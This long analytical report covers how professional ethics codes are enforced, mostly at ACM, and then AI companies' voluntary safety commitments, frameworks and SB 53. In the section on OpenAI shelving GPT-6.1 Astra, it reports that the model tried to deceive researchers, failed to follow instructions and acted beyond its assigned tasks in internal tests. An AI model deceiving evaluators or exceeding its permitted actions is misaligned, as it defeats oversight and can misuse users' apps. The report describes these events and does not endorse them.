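| Fiscal year | New complaints | Dismissed without investigation | Unresolved | Upheld | Not upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 2018 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
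| 2020 | 43 | 19 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 2021 | 25 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2022 | 58 | 17 | 2 | 23 | 16 |
| 2023 | 36 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2024 | 66 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 2025 | 82 | 6 | 71 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 376 | 95 | 98 | 115 | 68 |

The totals understate how often complaints succeed, because ACM had not yet decided most of those from 2025. ACM has resolved nearly all of the 192 complaints it received from 2017 to 2022, and it upheld 80 of the 192, or about 42 percent.

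The 2023 article puts publication complaints at about 100 a year, of which about 35 were actionable, but no year in the table comes close to 100. The sources agree better on the number of investigations, which is 20 to 30 a year in the article's own table and averages about 21 for 2017 to 2022 in ACM's newer figures. The complaint counts may differ because the article included hopeless complaints that ACM never entered in its records. By either count, publication complaints far outnumber complaints under the code.

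Some of that gap is due to jurisdiction, because the code binds only members, while the publication rules apply to anyone who submits a paper to ACM. But jurisdiction can't explain why there are so few code complaints per member, since any member's conduct at work could in principle lead to one.

### Evidence, motive and penalty

In a publication case, ACM usually has the most important evidence before anyone complains. The paper is in its library or submission system, and software can compare the text with earlier work. In one case the software caught authors who had sent nearly identical papers to an ACM conference and another society's journal at the same time. ACM rejected the conference paper and barred the authors from its publications for a year. Investigating a programmer whose employer shipped unsafe software would require the employer's code, test results and emails, which ACM has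 no power to demand.

Publication offences also tend to have a victim who knows what happened. One complainant found that a former adviser had published their thesis work without naming them as an author. Of the 82 complaints in fiscal 2025, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 were about peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. Only three alleged falsified research or similar misconduct. False results can endanger people outside the field, who seldom read the paper.

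ACM's policy against harassment at its events gives some support to this explanation. Between 2018 and 2023 it produced 10 to 15 complaints a year, more than the ethics code did, though it covers a much narrower range of conduct. Someone who is harassed knows it at once, while a user of badly tested software may never learn that a particular programmer skipped the tests.

Even when misconduct has a victim, people may be afraid to complain. In a collusion ring, researchers secretly agree to review one another's papers and rate them highly. At ACM's *SGB Meeting* (2024), which brought together the leaders of its special interest groups, participants discussed how hard such rings are to find when nobody dares to report them. The people most likely to know about a ring are often junior researchers whose careers depend on the offenders.

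Once ACM has decided a case, it can impose a penalty that an academic will feel. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) sets out five levels:

1. a warning for an honest or correctable mistake;
2. retraction or rejection of the paper;
3. a one-year ban from publishing with ACM, reviewing for it or helping to run its conferences;
4. a two-year ban for intentional or repeated misconduct;
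5. a five-year ban for the worst cases, with notice to the offender's employer and referral to the ethics committee.

ACM can go further in exceptional cases. The organisers of several conferences added citations of their own work to other people's papers, sometimes without the authors' knowledge, and collaborators padded their own reference lists. Together they affected more than 100 papers. ACM barred the main offender for 25 years and another for ten.

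An assistant professor typically has about six years to publish enough to earn a permanent post, so a five-year publishing ban could end her career in computing research. The same ban would barely affect a programmer who never publishes. In *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (2024), Marty Wolf and Catherine Flick, the chair and vice chair of ACM's ethics committee, suggest extending the code to everyone who publishes with ACM, partly because losing that privilege would matter to academics. They acknowledge that this would still miss many people who work in computing.

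ACM enforces the bans through a database that conference chairs, editors and other officials must check before appointing anyone. In nearly a year of use, they ran close to 400,000 queries, and none returned a person barred from the role in question. ACM takes this as good evidence that offenders comply voluntarily. That may be right, but the figure partly reflects how officials use the database, since SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, planned to let candidates decline a post before it checked their names. SIGCHI also found bans on reviewing much harder to monitor.

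### The investigation after ISCA 2019

ACM's best-documented case began in June 2019, when Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide shortly before the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a leading conference on computer design that had accepted his paper. Retraction Watch's *After grad student suicide, misconduct findings, university suspends professor* (2021) recounts anonymous allegations that someone had tampered with the paper's review and that Chen's supervisor, Tao Li, had forced him to publish faulty results.

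ACM and IEEE, the conference's joint sponsors, first left the investigation of the review process to a four-person committee. Two of the four were leading members of the conference's programme committee, which had chosen the papers, though none of the four had reviewed Chen's. Babak Falsafi and Josep Torrellas, who chaired the two groups behind the conference, announced in *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper* that the investigators had interviewed members of the programme committee and found no evidence of misconduct. In *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*, they denied that it had been a self-investigation, on the grounds that representatives of ACM and IEEE had taken part throughout. That made the inquiry less closed, but half the investigators still came from the programme committee, whose work was in question.

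In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted reviewers' comments and other confidential details of the paper's review. It was the first evidence that ACM could verify. ACM then set up a new committee, screened its members for conflicts of interest and hired a law firm and professional investigators. According to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), the investigators:

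- opened anonymous telephone and email tip lines;
- contacted about 75 members of the programme committee and interviewed about 20 people in depth;
- translated and summarised hundreds of messages and social media posts;
- examined several electronic devices forensically;
- spent more than 800 hours on the case between March and September 2020.

This time the evidence was "clear and convincing." Several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores and had arranged for others to write supportive messages for the reviewers to post. One author had made a co-author go ahead with the paper even though the co-author had repeatedly expressed doubts about the results. Investigators also found breaches of confidentiality at two other conferences.

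The committee thought some witnesses had not been fully candid, and it lacked the evidence to connect other signs of wrongdoing to particular people. ACM's Publications Board imposed penalties ranging from warning letters to a 15-year ban. The board did not name the offenders, which angered many computer scientists.

The committee then filed its own complaint under the ethics code, this time against Li, with the investigators' report as evidence. On 11 June 2021 ACM's governing Council voted unanimously to revoke his membership. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* names him and says he coerced Chen into publishing after Chen raised concerns about the results. ACM normally keeps such cases confidential, but the Council ordered a public statement, hoping to deter others. Times Higher Education's *Florida professor quits after graduate assistant’s suicide* (2021) reports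 that Li had already agreed to leave the university.

The ethics committee therefore received a case that professional investigators had already proved. An ordinary member complaining about a colleague could not supply comparable evidence. The expulsion probably added little to Li's punishment, since ACM also banned him from its publications until 2036.

The two inquiries suggest that a failure to find evidence may reflect the limits of the search more than the conduct under investigation. The first inquiry missed a witness and received no direct reports of improper behaviour. The second had more money, more independence and a source willing to leak. It is hard to tell which of these was decisive, but without the leak there would probably have been no second inquiry.

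### The ethics committee and the dispute over disclosure

Most complaints under the code get nothing like this treatment. The Committee on Professional Ethics had 21 members in June 2024, and as far as it knew, only four worked in industry. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists one meeting of the full committee in the year to June 2024 and dozens of smaller ones about complaints. The committee's $30,000 budget was all for projects, such as guidance on the code and its role in AI ethics, with nothing for investigations. ACM pays for some investigations centrally, and it spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees across all its policies in the second half of 2022.

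The procedure also gives ACM many ways to decline a case. Under the version in force in 2022, ACM expected complaints within 180 days of the alleged violation, although the committee's chair could accept late ones. If the same limit applied to the complaint against Li, it needed such an exception, because his conduct dated from 2017 to 2019. A dangerous software flaw can easily stay hidden for longer than 180 days. IEEE now allows five years for complaints.

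The chair and ACM's chief executive could refuse any complaint at their discretion, including one in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest." An employer would nearly always have such an interest in its own software. If a case went to a full hearing, three-fourths of all Council members had to agree on both the violation and the penalty. But the chair could open a case without a complaint, and an accused member could accept a hearing before three Council members instead of a full hearing. ACM updated the procedure in 2024, and appeals now go to ACM's Appeals Committee rather than to the president alone.

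Anger over the unnamed ISCA offenders led ACM to reconsider its secrecy. *Report from the ACM Disclosure Committee*, a notice from ACM's special interest group on computer architecture (SIGARCH), attributes much of the debate to activism by SIGARCH members. ACM appointed a committee in 2021, and in March 2023 the committee asked members to comment on a draft policy.

For violations that were more than minor, the draft would have allowed ACM to tell the offender's employer. If the investigation found harm that some members of a research community already knew about, ACM would also have given that community's leaders the offender's name, the finding and the penalty. Under existing practice, those leaders learned of a ban only if the offender volunteered for an activity it covered. The draft also called for yearly totals of complaints and their outcomes, and a review of the policy by June 2027.

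The committee argued that disclosure would help people protect themselves and make victims more willing to come forward. It also saw a risk that disclosure would punish people too harshly. Even confidential disclosures had leaked, and some communities had shunned offenders in ways that went well beyond ACM's penalty. ACM cannot control how severe these informal penalties are, and they can fall on people who are only suspected.

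An American law firm reviewed the draft and warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant." Leaving out the offender's name would not remove the risk if people familiar with the events could still tell who it was. The firm added that ACM had no duty to identify known harassers and could already disclose information in cases of serious harm. One member on ACM's forum wanted to delete a clause allowing exceptions to the policy, partly because of this legal risk.

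This is better evidence of legal caution than anything available for ASCE or IEEE, because ACM published its lawyers' conclusions. But their advice was about what ACM should reveal after finding someone guilty, so it gave ACM no reason to investigate fewer complaints about dangerous software or to withhold anonymous totals.

ACM seems to have settled on the least risky part of the draft. The minutes of the November 2024 meeting record a decision to publish totals for harassment and code cases, with anonymised examples, but no decision to share names more widely. ACM had already published comparable totals for publication cases without apparent difficulty. Its president, Yannis Ioannidis, also announced a task force on how the society handles violations, because the processes varied and some steps needed reform.

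### Companies and unlicensed programmers

ACM's code does not apply to companies. Wolf and Flick imagine ACM trying to investigate Alphabet over YouTube's recommendations. It is unclear who would conduct the interviews, whether employees could speak without fear of retaliation, or what penalty would be reasonable. ACM could publicly criticise a company, but large technology companies help pay for its conferences and might retaliate. Wolf and Flick worry that companies that give generously would then face less scrutiny than others.

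One proposed alternative is a "name and praise" system, in which companies would join a society as corporate members, commit to high standards and earn recognition for practices shown to work. It would be cheaper to run and less likely to lead to lawsuits. It would do little about companies that don't care about praise, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that, unless someone checks, a company can get the reputation without meeting the standards.

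Programmers who ignore a danger also rarely have a licence to lose. Texas began to recognise software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998, but in May 1999 ACM's Council opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The following year ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society on developing software engineering as a profession, because the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

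ACM objected mainly because it thought software engineering did not yet have enough methods that experts agreed would produce safe work. A licensing exam has to test such methods, so a licence might have reassured the public without good reason. The exams for other engineers also covered physical sciences that many programmers never use. These were serious objections to licensing every programmer, but they were weaker for someone writing the control software of a medical device, whom even an imperfect licence would have put under a licensing board's authority.

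Supporters of licensing eventually got an exam, which NCEES, the licensing boards' national association, first offered in 2013. When NCEES announced in 2018 that it would discontinue the exam, only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. The last sitting was in April 2019.

So few candidates came forward largely because most employers did not require the licence and most developers could legally work without one. The exam required extra study and a fee, and those who passed faced a new risk of discipline. The optional licence therefore attracted almost nobody, but the low numbers provide little evidence about whether a compulsory licence for safety-critical work would have made software safer.

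### Does reading the code change decisions?

Because sanctions are so rare, the code's effect on most programmers depends on whether it persuades them. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They adapted an earlier experiment on ethical behaviour and ran it with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

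The participants read 11 short scenarios about problems at work and chose what to do in each. The problems included collecting users' data, code quality, honesty towards customers and whether to report something. The researchers told one group to consider ACM's ethics code when deciding, and observed no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group that received no such instruction.

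The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Suppose the 168 participants were split evenly between the two groups, and half the control group chose the more ethical answer to a question. For the researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, about 71 percent of the other group would have had to choose that answer. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent with the same reliability would have required nearly 800 participants.

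Hypothetical scenarios also leave out most of what makes such decisions difficult, since nobody in the experiment could lose a job or miss a deadline. A code might help more when a manager is pressing an engineer to cut corners and the engineer needs something to cite, which Davis considers a code's most important use. Or it might help less, because people may behave better in a hypothetical scenario than under pressure. A single reading of a code is also a weak test of what years of training could do.

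The result still weakens the case for an unenforced code that societies justify mainly as guidance, since participants had the code in front of them and were told to use it, which is more of a reminder than most working programmers get. But the experiment did not test enforcement, because nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the code. A follow-up could tell only some participants about real cases in which ACM had punished members for breaking the code, but ACM would first have to publish more of those cases.

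## What AI companies promised from 2023, and what followed when promises were broken

The developers in that experiment faced no penalty for ignoring a code. Neither did the AI companies that began making safety promises to governments in 2023. In July of that year Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each promised to:

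1. test its models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish its models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses;
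7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The three-page document did not define how much testing or security would be enough, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without following them. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

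### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at an international summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach as the science developed, but they had to publish their reasons.

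The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some of the promises in the two documents are easy for outsiders to check, but others are almost impossible.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Whether the company did so, and when |
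| Explain changes of approach (Seoul) | Whether it published reasons |
| Report a model's abilities and limits (White House) | Whether a report exists, but seldom whether it is complete |
| Protect model weights (both) | Very little without access to the company |
| Halt if risks stay above the thresholds (Seoul) | Little, unless the thresholds are measurable and the company shares its test results |
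| Protect children and advance privacy (White House) | Almost nothing, because the text sets no standard |

Companies had a mixed record on even the easiest promise to check, which was to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the 12 were among the 16 original signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies. Two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published something. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

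The deadline probably prompted some companies to act, since they announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the Seoul text set no penalty for missing it.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 White House signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

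| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The companies' average score was about 53 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92 percent, was for identifying AI-generated content, partly because companies that made no audio or images got those points automatically.

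A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may have good reasons for not describing its security in detail. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Some companies assessed themselves even more generously. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, and Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

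The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as in the study, would have agreed on about half, so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, which a company and its critics could easily read differently.

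The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but the companies whose business the commitments fit best are also members. The study also does not show whether signing changed any company's behavior. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care because a federal database recorded both groups' emissions, but no such database exists for AI safety.

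### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed review of the frameworks that followed Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

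The review is useful mainly for judging whether anyone could tell if a company had broken its promises. Its scores don't measure compliance, because the Seoul text never required companies to match the nuclear industry, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

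In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, but all 12 include provisions for revising the framework itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited in early 2026, partly because there were no standard audits.

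Several companies also measured their risks against those of competitors. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, the company may justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Each such decision can be reasonable, but the added risk can accumulate. If companies took turns accepting 10 percent more risk than their riskiest rival, the accepted risk would reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten decisions.

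Stelling and colleagues found that two companies had weakened their frameworks during 2025 without clearly explaining why:

- xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its new text said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.
- xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with the words "may notify."
- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates.
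- Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function."

Either company may have kept stricter rules internally. But the Seoul commitments required them to publish their reasons, so even if the companies were free to make these edits, the edits may have broken the commitments.

### Promises by OpenAI, Google and xAI

xAI's revised framework was also late. In February 2025 it published a draft and promised a final version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline had passed without one. xAI published the final version in August, about three months late, and does not appear to have explained the delay. The main consequence was bad publicity. The delay did not even produce a stronger document, since the August version was the one with the weaker commitments.

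Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company reports a model's safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But calling a model experimental does little to protect members of the public who are already using it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, according to TIME. The Seoul text requires transparency but sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google could plausibly deny a breach.

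OpenAI's promise included a number but was still hard to check. In July 2023, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The pledge was to last four years, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure the 20 percent. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the original amount would be only about 5 percent of everything it used over the four years.

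The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute." Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had "a lot more to do." OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how much the team received. The public learned of the shortfall mainly because some of the employees best placed to notice it left or talked to a reporter.

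### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, under which the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

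Anthropic's promise had never been unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version of the policy, in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

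Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
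- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to provide alone. A RAND report judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible."

The promise was also about to become much harder to keep. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He thought the company could meet the matching security standard in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

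Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also points to competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace. The company's new promises are therefore narrower and depend on what competitors do. The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

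| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

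None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards, and promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also began publishing safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It kept those promises, although launching a project is much easier than getting results from it.

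The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Read literally, Anthropic would have broken the old promise only by training or releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and it withdrew the promise before that question arose. But people who had relied on the promise lost the same protection as if Anthropic had broken it.

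Anthropic can change its own safety policy, whereas an engineer accused of violating the American Society of Civil Engineers' code cannot rewrite that code before the hearing. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance warning.

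An earlier revision had raised the same problem on a smaller scale. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its security standard, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It said that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the biological threats it had in mind were more likely to come from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions. That may be correct, but narrowing a standard just as it comes into force gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious.

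### The case for revisable promises

Karnofsky argues that people should judge each revision on its merits instead of presuming that a company was wrong to change its mind. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks.

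A promise made years in advance can turn out to be a mistake. It may force a company to put its best engineers on a measure that does little for safety and to delay more useful work. Staff who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from less glamorous security work.

A strict promise can also distort the evidence. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a ruinous pause, the people assessing the model have a reason to conclude that it has not. Williams and Freund argue that the escape clause would similarly have rewarded Anthropic for claiming that its models added little to the risk competitors were already creating. They were initially rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more positively, because they preferred honesty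 about the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep.

These are good arguments for letting companies revise their promises, but weaker ones for letting them do it alone. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises at modest cost, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. An outside body with the power to approve changes could let a company correct a mistake but stop it from dropping a promise merely because keeping the promise had become expensive.

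A public record of changes at least lets outsiders see whether a company is strengthening or weakening its commitments. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April it strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it narrowed the guarantee of a fully unredacted risk report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

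Karnofsky expected such policies to work largely through embarrassment, because a company would not want to fall short of a standard it had publicly linked to safety. But that would only motivate a company to take measures that cost less than falling short. If falling short would cost it $500 million in lost trust, staff and sales, the company would build a $100 million safeguard to avoid that loss, but it would not accept a pause that cost $10 billion.

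Anthropic's record fits this reasonably well. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without a very similar policy. The company described the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, but it gave up the promise that might have stopped its main business for years. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

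### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

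OpenAI gave up what reports described as a major improvement while it was releasing new models every few weeks. No law is known to have forced the decision, though some laws now require companies to follow their own frameworks. The decision is some evidence that voluntary standards can affect a release.

However, OpenAI lost perhaps only a month or two, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers have little use for an assistant that deceives them and uses their apps without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that was dangerous mainly to other people. OpenAI also judged the model by its own standard. Under its framework, the company's leaders make the final decision and can act without its safety advisory group, so they could have chosen to release the model.

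### Resignations and public statements

When nobody can fine a company for breaking a promise, its critics have to rely on informal penalties, which have worked at least once. In May 2024, shortly after Leike's resignation, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from those terms. The evidence was a written contract, the practice was hard to defend, and the company lost little by dropping it. Anthropic's policy now includes a promise not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

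In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, AISN #81, that public attention to the risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken." According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

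Neither resignation is known to have changed a specific decision. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that Coxon resigned, but the test results are enough to explain that. Anthropic gave outside assessors more access in October, but it had been working towards more outside review since February. Better evidence would be an internal record or a public company statement that executives reversed a decision because of a departure.

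Resigning can also weaken a company's internal checks. Someone who writes safety reports can notice problems that outsiders can't see, but loses that access by leaving. In October, Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If enough of them did, the companies might find it harder to recruit, but the staff who remained might be less inclined to object.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement declaring Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organisers cited Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, and the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' newsletter, AISN #86.

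A large number of signatures shows that the criticism is widespread, but not that it is fair. Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, so the signatories probably wanted different things from Anthropic. By early December it was too soon to know whether the company would restore any of its old commitments in response. The statement came shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. If investors paid 1 percent less for a company worth $500 billion (an invented figure), the loss would be $5 billion, far more than any professional society could impose. But investors may well see a promise to pause as a threat to their returns, in which case they would pay more for a company that had dropped it.

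## Laws of 2025 and 2026 that hold AI companies to their own safety frameworks

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. The law requires an AI company to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it lets the state sue if the company does not. It sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A company still writes most of its own promises and can change them, but it can no longer ignore a promise that remains in its framework. Most voluntary commitments fail because nobody has clear authority over a breach, and SB 53 gives that authority to a public official.

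### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally called, covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, a model can become more dangerous without reaching that number. The heaviest duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Drawing on the statute and on *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the main ones are to:

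- publish a framework that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft;
- follow that framework;
- report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

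The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It therefore mostly doesn't cover a company's promises about bias or privacy.

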